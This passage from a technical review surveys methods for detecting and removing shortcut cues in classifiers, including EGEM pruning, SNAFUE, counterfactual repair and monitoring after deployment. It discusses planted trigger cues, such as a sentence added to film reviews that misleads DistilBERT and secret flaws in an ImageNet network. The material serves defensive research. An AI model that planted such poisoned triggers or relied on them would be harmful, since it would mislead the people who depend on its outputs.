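On a clean picture a₃ is 0, so the gradient for its weight is 0, and the weight stays at 3 however long training lasts. EGEM lowers the weight because its second term penalises sensitivity to a₃ even when a₃ is 0.

A deep network may still lose a cue during fine-tuning, because training also changes the earlier layers that the tag detector depends on. This happened on the digits, although fine-tuning needed more than 200 images per class to reach 90% accuracy with the mark, while every other method reached it with 25. Fine-tuning also gave the best result when the network was telling cartons from envelopes. The failure on skin lesions may be partly due to the settings, because the researchers used a very low learning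 rate (10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻³ for the digits) and no penalty on large weights.

Fine-tuning also risks teaching the model a new cue from the small set of clean images. EGEM cannot introduce a new cue this way because it only reduces the influence of what the model has already learned.

### A sentence added to film reviews

PCA-EGEM also worked on text. Linhardt and colleagues trained the language model DistilBERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, after adding the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive training reviews. They then refined the model with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews that lacked the sentence.

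| Test reviews | Original model | After PCA-EGEM |
|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| With the sentence added to all | 50.0% | 88.8% |

The original model's accuracy fell to what it could have achieved by giving every review the same label. DistilBERT splits "unrefined" into pieces, including "fine", and explanations showed that the model relied mainly on this piece. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the word "unrefined", the model did not learn to use the sentence.

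On these figures, pruning is worthwhile only if the sentence becomes common enough in both positive and negative reviews. If a fraction p of reviews contained it regardless of sentiment, the original model's accuracy would be 92.4 − 42.4p and the refined model's would be 90.1 − 1.3p. The two are equal at p = 5.6%, and below that pruning would lose more accuracy than the hidden strategy would. If the sentence kept appearing only in positive reviews, pruning would bring no benefit. A user who does not know that the cue exists can measure the accuracy lost to pruning but cannot estimate p, and so cannot tell whether pruning is worthwhile.

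### Losing rare features

EGEM treats a valid feature that rarely occurs in the clean data much like a cue. Suppose the animal classifier had another unit that recognised horses lying down, with an activation of 2 on 1% of the clean pictures. Its average squared activation would be 0.04, and with λ = 0.5 its factor would be 0.07, so the network would lose 93% of a legitimate detector. If no clean picture showed a horse lying down, EGEM would remove the detector entirely, and the buyer could not tell from the accuracy on clean pictures.

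Linhardt and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they varied the number of clean images from 25 to 700 per class. Small samples often substantially improved accuracy on images with the cue, but accuracy on clean images tended to fall because the sample did not cover all the features the model needed. Larger samples usually helped, but not on the digits or one of the carton tasks, perhaps because they activated more units, which weakened the pruning.

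They also tested pruning on a model with no planted cue. They trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity portraits, and refined it with 200 approved portraits from each class. They then compared recall, the share of blond people the network found, across groups of portraits. Recall rose substantially for several groups where it had been low, such as men and people with neckties or goatees, but hardly changed overall. Heatmaps suggested that the original network had treated shirt and suit collars as evidence against blond hair. To check this, the researchers covered the bottom of each portrait with a picture of a wall, and recall for these groups rose again.

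Recall fell for people with hats and for blurry portraits. Hair is hard to see in these portraits, so the original network had probably relied on weak substitutes such as lipstick or heavy makeup. Linhardt and colleagues argue that pruning removed these substitutes because such portraits were rare in the approved sample. Makeup is only a cue in this task, so the method arguably did its job, but the user would still find fewer blond people with hats. In the groups where recall rose, the network often also misidentified more people as blond.

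The researchers suggest that generated examples might fill gaps in the clean data. They also suggest comparing the original and pruned models in use to see where their answers differ. BIFOLD lists reducing the damage to useful units as a goal for future work.

### Choosing the strength without seeing the cue

Someone has to choose λ. The ideal value would remove the cue and leave everything else intact, but a user without examples of the cue cannot measure how much of its effect remains. Linhardt and colleagues instead prune as strongly as the clean data allow. They first reduce the choice for all the layers to a single number α, by limiting the average factor in layer l of L to

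τ_l = 1 − (1 − α)(l − 1)/(L − 1)

With five layers and α = 0.2, the limits are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so pruning becomes stronger towards the output. The user then tries several values of α and keeps the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on held-out clean data by no more than a set amount, called the slack. The researchers used a slack of 5% in the main experiments and recommend 1% to 5% as a rule of thumb.

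The best slack differed from task to task. On the digits, a slack of 5% lowered accuracy by about 4%, although a slack of zero would have removed the mark's effect without any loss. In the carton tasks, reducing the slack to 1% left more of the watermark's influence in place. Linhardt and colleagues chose the recommended range from these same results, which include accuracy on images with the cue. It is unclear whether that range suits a new model with an unknown cue, though PCA-EGEM did better than the other methods over a wide range of values.

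The user of EGEM has no examples of the cue, but having a few might not make the choice much easier. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five other repair methods on small data sets where very few inputs broke the link between cue and label. With so few of these inputs in the validation data, they could not reliably choose between models or settings.

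### When the approval itself is wrong

The experiments test pruning more directly than they test the audit meant to precede it. For the digits, skin lesions and ImageNet photographs, the researchers removed images that contained the cue and approved every remaining image that the network classified correctly, without anyone inspecting the explanations. For the blond-hair network, a program approved an explanation if at least 75% of the relevance fell within an area where hair usually appears.

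A real auditor might approve inputs that contain the cue. In the toy network, a few such mistakes would do little harm. If one in 50 of the clean horses had an unnoticed tag, c₃ would be about 0.02 and a tagged cat would still score only 0.06. A cue that accompanies its label throughout the audit data is more serious. In the detector of AI-generated photographs, for example, the units that respond to file format would have been activated as consistently as those for any valid feature, so EGEM would have preserved much of their influence. Pruning is therefore suited to cues that are absent or nearly absent from the audit data, and it protects much less against a common cue that the auditor overlooks. Linhardt and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve a flawed model because they are inattentive or see too many explanations, and suggest showing them a small, representative selection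 instead.

### Later work on pruning and repair

Researchers in Berlin have since pursued related approaches, mostly for cases where more is known about the cue. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, for example, repaired CLIP by removing units, but only after explanations had pointed to the cue. Delzer and Bender found that explanation-based repair methods generally did better than others, though they did not test EGEM.

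In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) count EGEM among the explanation-based repairs but do not test it either. Two of the paper's co-authors, Müller and Montavon, had helped develop EGEM. The paper calls such repairs promising but says they "have not yet fully delivered their potential", partly because attributions can miss a model's sensitivity to size, position or colour and cannot highlight something that is absent. This criticism applies only partly to EGEM, whose scaling rule uses activations instead of heatmaps. In further tests on the digits, PCA-EGEM coped with a shift in colour and with the removal of the lower part of a digit.

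The first half of EGEM's objective preserves approved explanations, but this may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) studied methods that train a model until its explanations match the ones people have provided. Methods that constrain attributions raised a measure of this match by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The models learned from data with planted shortcuts, and the training tried to correct explanations, whereas EGEM tries to keep them. Even so, the small gain in accuracy suggests that good explanations alone do not guarantee a change in behaviour, so any protection from EGEM has to come from the second half of its objective, which reduces exposure. The result is also a reason to judge a repair with a cue test.

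### How often units mix valid and invalid features

The harm from pruning depends largely on entanglement, the extent to which the same units or directions encode both valid features and cues. When valid features and cues overlap in this way, weak pruning leaves part of the cue in place, and strong pruning damages the valid features. Linhardt and colleagues consider this one reason their method rarely removes a cue completely.

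They measured the overlap indirectly by training the digit network with different cues. For each cue, they recorded how the activations in a layer changed when they added it to an image, and calculated

sparsity = ‖change‖₂ / ‖change‖₁

The ratio divides the square root of the sum of the squared changes by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 if only one unit changes and 2/4 = 0.5 if four units change equally. The three-pixel mark produced the most concentrated change. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that this may be why pruning unit by unit worked well for the mark but reduced accuracy for blur, a colour shift and the removal of the lower part of the digit. PCA-EGEM worked well for all four cues. The researchers expect better methods of separating features to help further, and suggest pruning within the subspaces that Chormai and colleagues used to split heatmaps.

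Research on language models in 2026 suggests that individual units (neurons) may mix features less than many researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to break activations into interpretable parts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise found that most neurons in a related model had a single dominant role, though some were mixed.

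If the same held for the units that detect cues, the simpler version of EGEM might often be enough. A neuron that detected only a cue would stay inactive on clean inputs, so scaling it down would not damage anything valid. Cammarata's distinction between positive and negative activations would matter here, because EGEM squares the activation, which loses its sign. If a neuron activated positively for praise in a review and negatively for an irrelevant phrase, the praise in clean reviews would keep EGEM from scaling down either response. Using a separate scaling factor for each sign would avoid this.

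Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is of limited help for pruning, because a neuron could still respond to a valid feature in one input and to a cue in another. Its activity on clean inputs would then preserve its response to the cue. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A cue might be spread out in the same way, but that alone would not protect it from EGEM, which weakens all inactive neurons together.

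The number of neurons a model needs may be a greater difficulty. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the relevant activations on each pass through the model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But the set of weak neurons changes from one input to the next, whereas EGEM assigns each neuron a permanent factor. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to this work, tested 23 open models with the same permitted rise in error. For each piece of text, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A few thousand clean inputs might therefore leave many useful neurons in a large model inactive, and EGEM would weaken these along with the cue.

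None of these studies tested whether pruning removes a hidden strategy. They mainly examined neurons in the blocks of a language model that process each position in the text separately. The film review experiment instead pruned the outputs of the attention blocks, which combine information from different positions. Cammarata also studied an image classifier, InceptionV1, and found that how easily its neurons could be interpreted depended on the architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after design changes that kept the network's size and training data the same. A user who wants to prune an image classifier neuron by neuron would therefore need to examine that network's neurons first, and PCA-EGEM remains the safer choice if they turn out to be mixed.

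## The case for generating the missing inputs

Pruning can weaken an undiscovered cue, but the auditor never learns what the cue was. Other researchers want to find it by generating inputs that the audit data lack. Casper and colleagues, who planted the smiley face described earlier, argue for this most directly. They write that explanation methods have uncovered few previously unknown flaws, partly because most of these methods analyse a model on a fixed data set. If an auditor already has pictures that contain the cue, checking the model's answers on them may work as well as explaining those answers. The buyer of the animal classifier has no tagged pictures, but does have the model, whose parameters still reflect the tagged horses in its training data. The buyer could therefore use the model to generate pictures that it labels "horse".

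### Heatmaps against an edge detector

To compare methods on flaws with known causes, Casper and colleagues planted 12 flaws in a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each flaw made the network give an unrelated answer when a particular cue was present. Four of the cues were small pasted images, four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, and four were everyday objects, such as a fork, that happened to be in the photograph. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a buyer who had never seen the original network would have had no reason to suspect anything.

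They first gave attribution methods an easier task than the buyer's by supplying photographs that contained the pasted images. They produced heatmaps with 16 methods and measured how closely each heatmap matched the area the pasted image covered. For comparison, they used an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in a picture without using the network.

Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, not including layer-wise relevance propagation, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. However, Casper and colleagues used off-the-shelf versions of all 16 methods, and their measure compares heatmaps pixel by pixel, whereas an auditor only has to notice that a heatmap highlights something odd. They also caution that occlusion has known difficulties with very small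 or very large features and with combinations of features.

### Drawing a picture that raises the score

*Feature synthesis* does not need a picture of the cue. In its basic form, the software starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the score of a chosen class. If x is the picture and f(x) is the score, each step is

x ← x + η ∇ₓ[ f(x) − λR(x) ]

where η is the size of the step, R(x) is a penalty on pictures that people could not read, such as ones with abrupt changes from pixel to pixel, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

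In the toy network, the horse score is a₂ + 3a₃. A horse adds 2 to the score and a tag adds 3, so an optimiser that could draw both would produce a tagged horse. Starting from a clean picture would not work, because the tag detector's gradient is zero there. A random start may activate the tag detector slightly, and the gradient then leads towards a full tag. Casper and colleagues made 100 pictures with each method and kept the ten that scored best.

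Without constraints, the result is often a noise-like pattern that raises the score but shows nothing recognisable. Some methods therefore shift or resize the picture at random during the optimisation, so that only patterns that still raise the score after these changes remain. Others build the picture from waves of different frequencies or generate it with a small network. The strongest constraint is to use an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, and adjust its internal activations instead of the pixels. The result then tends to look like a photograph of something.

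### Searching for real pictures

Casper and colleagues also developed a method that returns real pictures. They call it SNAFUE, short for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings". An embedding here is the list of activations that a picture produces in the layer just before the network's output. The method has four steps:

1. Use an image generator to make small synthetic pictures that push the network towards a chosen class when pasted into photographs.
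2. Compute embeddings for these synthetic pictures and for a large pool of real ones.
3. Select the real pictures whose embeddings are most similar to the synthetic ones, leaving out any that the network already associates with the chosen class.
4. Paste the selected pictures into photographs and keep those that raise the probability of the class the most.

The third step uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings u and v:

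cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose a blurry synthetic picture activates the toy network's horse and tag detectors at (0.2, 1). A real photograph of a copyright tag with activations (0, 0.9) has a similarity of 0.98 to the synthetic picture, while a photograph of a horse with activations (2, 0) has a similarity of 0.20. The auditor would therefore see the photograph of the tag instead of the blurry picture.

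The pool contained 265,457 pictures. The pictures need no labels and need not come from the auditor's own data, so the buyer could use public photographs, some of which would probably have copyright tags. SNAFUE cannot find a feature that the pool lacks, and it may miss one that the pool contains. When the researchers added the four pasted images to the pool, the right one appeared among the top ten results in only two cases.

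### What people could identify

The researchers tested seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones, SNAFUE and a version that retrains the image generator. For each flaw, they showed people ten pictures made with one method and asked which of eight options the pictures resembled. Each method had its own group of 100 participants, and guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. These are the average shares of participants who chose the right cue:

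| Method | Pasted images | Styles | Objects | All 12 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, which reconstructs a small region of pixels | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Internal units, picture built from waves | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Class score, picture built from waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Internal units, picture drawn by a small network | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Class score, picture drawn by a small network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
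| Patch optimised pixel by pixel | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Patch from an adjusted image generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Patch from a retrained image generator (new) | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE (new) | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Pictures from all nine methods | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

People were best at identifying the objects, although these were the weakest of the planted flaws. An object changed the network's answer in 31% to 43% of test pictures, compared with 92% to 98% for pasted images and 82% to 100% for styles. People may therefore fail to identify a cue even when it strongly affects the network's answer. The comparison between types is imperfect because participants chose among words for the objects and among pictures for the other cues.

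No method worked for the styles. TABOR's 27% is above chance, but its pictures looked essentially like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the others. Styles affect the whole picture, as do blur and file compression, which heatmaps also fail to show.

The survey was easier than a real audit because the right answer was always among the options and the researchers knew which class to optimise for. An auditor who had no particular class in mind would have to examine every one. The survey also didn't include pictures made from a network without a flaw, so it doesn't measure how often people would report a flaw that isn't there.

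### Four secret flaws

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later competition that kept the multiple-choice survey and invited researchers to beat the original benchmark's 49% with new methods. An entry that retrained an image generator set a new record. In a second challenge, entrants had to name the secret cues for four further flaws in the same network, without any options to choose from. These cues were everyday objects that changed the network's answer in only 18% to 40% of test pictures.

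Two of the five entries identified all four objects, two identified three, and one, which used SNAFUE, identified only the spoon. One of the successful entries, TextCAVs, generated no images. It works like TCAV but derives a concept's direction from a word instead of example pictures. A language model supplied the words to try.

Both successful entries also compared the flawed network with a sound one. TextCAVs, for example, ranked words by how much more sensitive the flawed network was to them. Comparison matters because a class's valid features also raise its score. Another entrant found that maximising the class score tended to obscure the planted cue with ordinary features of the class. A sound network for common objects is easy to obtain, but a hospital with a specialised model may have nothing to compare it with, or only another model that learned the same cue from the same public data.

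Planted flaws may be much easier to find than accidental ones, as Casper and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced the benchmark. The organisers defend planted flaws in the competition report as a "basic sanity check". With an accidental flaw, nobody knows the right answer for certain, so nobody can score the methods.

Some evidence comes from an ordinary ImageNet classifier without planted flaws. Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on it and found that adding a cat to a picture of an envelope could make the network predict "carton", and that adding a young child to a picture of a tandem could make it predict "tricycle". They attribute both errors to biases in the data. Other errors had a different cause. Black and white birds, for instance, made the network predict "killer whale", presumably because it represents the two animals similarly. An auditor would have to distinguish such confusions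 from shortcut cues. Without a list of the network's real flaws, nobody can tell how many the search missed.

### Whether an optimised picture reflects normal behaviour

A network may process an optimised picture differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on an ordinary ImageNet network. They optimised a picture for each class score and compared the activations it produced with those from photographs, layer by layer. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means no more similar than photographs of different classes. Similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A picture optimised for "cat" could therefore get a high cat score through processing that the network does not use for photographs of cats.

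Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what such pictures can reveal. Suppose an auditor knows only which pictures give a score f its highest and lowest values, and what those values are. For any rule that predicts the scores of other pictures from this information, there is a network with the same extremes for which the rule's largest error is at least

(f_max − f_min) / 2

Always guessing the midpoint does no worse than this. The result holds even if the auditor knows that f is a neural network.

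In the toy network, if the horse detector cannot exceed 2 and the tag detector cannot exceed 1, a tagged horse has the highest possible score, 5, and a clean cat has the lowest, 0. A different network that computes 2.5 × a₂ × a₃ gives them the same scores, which are also its highest and lowest, so the optimised picture is the same for both networks. But a tagged cat scores 3 in the toy network and 0 in the other, so only the toy network misclassifies it as a horse.

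A cue test would distinguish the two networks. Geirhos and colleagues recommend optimised pictures for exploring a network but not for confirming a belief about it. Casper and colleagues' use of them fits this advice, because a picture only has to suggest the tag, which the auditor can then paste onto photographs of cats. SNAFUE and the methods that optimise patches already measure effects on real photographs during the search, so they do not depend on a single maximum. The objection is more serious for an auditor who looks at a few optimised pictures, sees only horses and approves the model. In the planted-flaw benchmark, people using several of the methods recognised the planted flaws no more often than chance.

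### Changing a picture until the answer flips

Software can start from a real picture, rather than drawing one from nothing, and change it as little as possible until the classifier gives a different answer. The result is called a *counterfactual*. In the toy network, a clean cat scores 0 and needs more than 1.5 to count as a horse. Making the cat more like a horse would require raising a₂ above 1.5, about three quarters of the way to a full horse, while adding a tag would require raising a₃ only a little above 0.5, about half a tag. A search for the smallest change would therefore tend to add a tag, if the software can draw one.

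Bender and colleagues use counterfactuals both to reveal cues and to repair the classifier. Their method is called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD):

1. A generative model changes each picture until the classifier's answer flips.
2. A teacher, either a person or another model, compares the two pictures and decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, the new picture joins the training data with its original label. A cat with an added tag, for example, joins as a cat.
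4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged data, and the process can repeat.

The teacher needs to recognise cats and horses but doesn't have to know in advance that tags are a problem. After the repair, the developers measure

feedback accuracy = accepted counterfactuals / all counterfactuals

where the teacher accepts a counterfactual if the true class really changed. A classifier that relied only on tags would score near 0, and one that relied only on the animals would score near 1. Developers can use this figure to decide when to stop, whereas ordinary validation accuracy would stay high as long as the validation data contained the same cue.

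The generative model is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures like those in its training data. Bender and colleagues guide it with a smoothed copy of the classifier, because the original classifier's gradients can lead to small changes that mean nothing to a person. The software also blocks changes it has already tried, so the next counterfactual for the same picture must change something else.

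### How well the repair worked

In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other repair methods on five two-class tasks. For four of the tasks, they limited the data to 1,000 images and linked a cue to the label in two ways. In both versions, 98% of one class lacked the cue. The other class had it in 98% of images in the "two-sided" version and in half of images in the "one-sided" version. The fifth task used 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which a follicle's size accidentally predicts its stage of growth.

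They calculated accuracy separately for each class with and without the cue, then averaged the four figures so that the common combinations of class and cue would not dominate the results. A classifier that relied entirely on the cue would score about 50% in a two-sided task.

| Task and cue | Version | Original | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of the background | Two-sided | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
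| | One-sided | 68.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | Two-sided | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| | One-sided | 59.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | Two-sided | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| | One-sided | 76.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | Two-sided | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| | One-sided | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicle stage; follicle size | As collected | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

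CFKD had the best result in six of the nine cases. On the one-sided tissue images, it left average accuracy unchanged and reduced accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The counterfactuals looked plausible to them, but judging whether a generated tissue image still shows cancer requires a specialist.

The comparison gave each side information that a real auditor may lack. The other methods received correct labels for which images contained the cue, and generally did worse when they used labels derived from clustered heatmaps. CFKD received no such labels, but its teacher was a classifier trained on balanced data without the misleading link. Delzer and Bender assume that a human expert could replace that classifier. With four counterfactuals per image, the expert would have to judge about 4,000 image pairs for a data set of 1,000 images.

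Both of the study's authors also worked on the 2025 paper, so the study does not independently confirm the earlier results. The CFKD figures are identical for the five cases the two papers share, so they probably come from the same runs. Some other figures changed. On the follicles, CFKD's lead over the next-best method shrank from 4.1 percentage points to 1.2, which means little with a test set of about 150 images.

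Bender and colleagues also varied the teacher and the generator. A human teacher improved the classifier on the simplest task, the squares, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance. On the two-sided tissue images, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 78.7% with their preferred generator, stayed at 55.3% with a second, and fell to 50.8% and 48.4% with two others.

### What a generator can draw

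In both studies, every training set contained the cue, and the diffusion model learned from the same images as the flawed classifier. The data mostly lacked examples that broke the link between cue and label. In the two-sided tasks, each rare combination had only eight training images. Bender and colleagues also tested CFKD on the squares and the watermarks with no such examples, and it still worked. Similarly, a generator trained on many tagged horses and only untagged cats can learn what a tag looks like from the horses and draw it on a cat.

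The buyer of the animal classifier has neither. The buyer's clean photographs contain no tags, so a diffusion model trained on them would probably turn cats into horses by changing the animal. The teacher would accept these counterfactuals, and feedback accuracy would be close to 1 even though the classifier still relied on tags. The buyer would get no more warning than heatmaps of clean pictures provide.

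A generator trained on a broader collection might avoid this problem. Casper and colleagues used a general image generator in the planted-flaw benchmark, and the synthesis methods needed no pictures of the planted cues. None of the object cues was an ImageNet class, yet 80% of participants on average could identify them from patches made by adjusting the generator. Only 25% could do so from patches made by optimising pixels directly, which removes the generator's limits. For the pasted images, which look less like ordinary photographs, the two approaches did about equally well, at 51% and 48%. A copyright tag is more like a pasted image than an object in a scene, so the buyer would have good reason to try both.

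## The case for flagging unfamiliar inputs after deployment

Audits, pruning and generated inputs all try to deal with a hidden strategy before anyone uses the model. Users can also monitor the model after deployment. The buyer of the animal classifier could not discover its use of the tag from clean photographs, but the first tagged photograph after deployment will activate a part of the network that stayed inactive throughout the audit. Software that compares each new decision with the ones the auditor approved could flag this photograph for review. It would not need the photograph's true label, which is required to monitor accuracy.

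The alarm would also give the auditor a picture that contains the cue. A heatmap of the tagged cat would highlight the tag, and the auditor could then run a cue test and repair the model. The hard part is picking this picture out of the thousands that arrive.

### Finding units that may detect cues

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, prepare for such a picture by searching the network for units that may have learned a cue. Their method needs no data, so the buyer of a third-party model could use it. It assumes that most units in a layer detect related things, such as fur and paws, and that a unit for a cue will stand apart from them. The method has five steps:

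1. For each unit in a layer, synthesise a few pictures that activate it as strongly as possible.
2. Feed these pictures back into the network and record how all the units in the layer respond.
3. Calculate the distance between every two units from the angle between their recorded responses.
4. Use an outlier-detection program to pick out the units that are far from the rest, and look at their synthetic pictures.
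5. If a unit seems to detect a cue, monitor its activation on new inputs.

Suppose a layer has one unit each for manes, hooves and copyright tags. The synthetic mane picture activates them at (1, 0.6, 0), the hoof picture at (0.6, 1, 0) and the tag picture at (0, 0, 1). If distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, the mane and hoof units are 1 − 1.2/1.36 ≈ 0.12 apart, and each is 1 away from the tag unit, so the tag unit is the outlier.

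Geirhos and colleagues found that networks process optimised pictures differently from photographs, which could undermine the second step. Bykov and colleagues checked this on the output units of an ImageNet network. The optimised pictures produced activations far from those of real photographs, but the angles between them were similar. Across eight ImageNet networks, the version of the distance used in their later searches correlated on average at 0.40 with measures of how closely the class names are related in meaning, compared with 0.40 to 0.50 for measures based on real photographs.

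### What DORA found

In one controlled test, Bykov and colleagues added yellow stripes to 15% of the cat pictures in a collection of animal photographs. They trained a network so that only ten of the 512 units in one layer responded to the stripes. Ten outlier-detection programs then tried to identify those units. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the programs scored between 0.51 and 0.97, so a buyer would not know which one to trust. The training concentrated the response to the stripes in a few units, which may not happen with an accidental cue.

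The results on public networks are more persuasive because nobody planted a cue in those networks. ImageNet has no class for watermarks, so a unit that detects writing is a plausible sign of a shortcut.

| Network | Units examined | Share flagged | What the flagged units included |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 1% | One detector of Chinese characters |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 1% | Four detectors of Chinese characters |
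| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 1% | One detector of Chinese characters |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 3.5% | Also a detector of Latin text |
| CLIP (ResNet50 version) | 2,048 | 0.25% | A detector of white backgrounds |

To check the ResNet18 unit, the researchers compared its activation on ordinary pictures and on pictures with random Chinese characters added. The activation distinguished the two sets with a score of 0.94. The network classified most of the synthetic pictures for this unit and its neighbours as "carton" or one of four other classes, which fits the known link between cartons and watermarks.

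The Latin text detector also survived when Bykov and colleagues retrained all the layers of DenseNet121 on chest X-rays. Its score for distinguishing pictures with Latin text from pictures without it was 0.81, compared with 0.84 before. X-rays often carry lettering, so a medical model built on this network could inherit a detector for a hospital tag. The score shows only that the network encodes the text. A cue test would be needed to establish whether the network's diagnoses rely on that text.

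Apart from the white-background detector, the units DORA flagged in CLIP seemed to respond to rare but natural concepts, and the researchers could not conclude that any of these were undesirable. They also acknowledge that DORA may miss a cue that many units share, because those units would not be unusual. Units that respond to several different things present another difficulty.

### Comparing a decision with the usual reasons

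DORA looks for one suspicious unit at a time. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, instead compare the whole set of reasons for a decision with those usual for its class. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), treats each unit in a layer as a concept and uses an attribution method, preferably layer-wise relevance propagation, to calculate how much each unit contributed to the decision. The contributions, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, form a vector ν.

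The software collects these vectors for many pictures of a class and fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes them as a few bell-shaped clusters:

p(ν) = Σ_i λ_i N(ν; μ_i, C_i)

N is the normal distribution, μ_i is the centre of cluster i, C_i describes the cluster's spread, and λ_i is its share of the pictures. Each centre is a prototype, a typical combination of reasons. One of the prototypes for flamingos, for example, covers birds standing in water. For a new picture, the software calculates

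L(ν) = log p(ν)

using the mixture for the predicted class, and flags the decision if L is unusually low. The difference ν − μ_i shows a reviewer which concepts the model used more or less than in the nearest prototype.

In one example, a network correctly recognised a flamingo, but the likelihood was slightly lower than usual. The network had relied more than usual on the water and less than usual on the colour red, because this flamingo was not very red. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong. Dreyer and colleagues also found a group of unusual decisions about pictures of cats sitting in cartons. The network correctly answered "carton" with high confidence, but its strategy was invalid because it partly treated the cat as evidence for a carton.

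The researchers measured how well the likelihood separates eight known animal classes from five other classes of the same family, such as other kinds of cat. They compared contributions with plain activations as the description of a decision, using the same scale from 0.5 to 1:

| Description of the decision | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions (layer-wise relevance propagation) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
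| Average activations | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Strongest activations | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Contributions worked better, probably because they leave out features that are present in the picture but don't affect the decision. Even so, scores of 0.71 to 0.83 mean many missed outliers or many false alarms.

PCX did much better at recognising pictures that had nothing to do with the task. For networks trained to identify bird species, it separated birds from pictures of things such as rooms and textures with an average score of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for a common method based on the network's confidence. On networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, another collection of everyday photographs, an existing method called Energy did slightly better than PCX.

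A tagged cat poses a different problem because the animal is familiar and only the reason for the classifier's answer is unfamiliar. The cats in cartons suggest that PCX can expose this kind of decision, but neither set of scores measures how often it does.

### Running two models side by side

EGEM prunes a model by weakening the units that were inactive on approved inputs. A user could keep the original model and run it alongside the pruned one. If the two models give different answers, the original may have relied on a feature that never appeared in the audit. Linhardt and colleagues suggest monitoring this discrepancy so that users can quickly correct biases that remain after deployment. They did not test it as an alarm, so they do not report how many hidden strategies it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

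Their experiment with blond hair gives some indirect support, because they noticed the shirt collars in heatmaps of portraits whose scores had changed strongly after pruning. But they did this in hindsight, on a finished test collection, and some disagreements, such as those over people in hats, had other causes.

The idea resembles an existing way to detect changes in unlabeled data. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) lists the detector STUDD, which raises an alarm based on the discrepancy between a "teacher" model and a "student". A student normally learns to imitate its teacher, whereas pruning makes the second model differ from the first where the audit data gave no support, which should make disagreement more informative about hidden strategies.

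### Watching for shifts in explanations

Other researchers monitor many explanations together, looking for *explanation shift*, a change in the distribution of attributions between two sets of inputs. *Explanation Shift* (2023) shows that this can reveal changes that don't appear in any single input feature. Its experiment used a model trained to predict the product of two features. Statistical tests on 50,000 samples didn't detect a change in either feature separately, but tests on their SHAP values detected one.

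A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose a model computes x₁ · x₂, where each feature is +1 or −1 equally often. If the features are independent, each one's SHAP value is half the product, so it is +½ or −½ equally often. If the two features always match in new data, each is still +1 half the time, but every SHAP value is +½.

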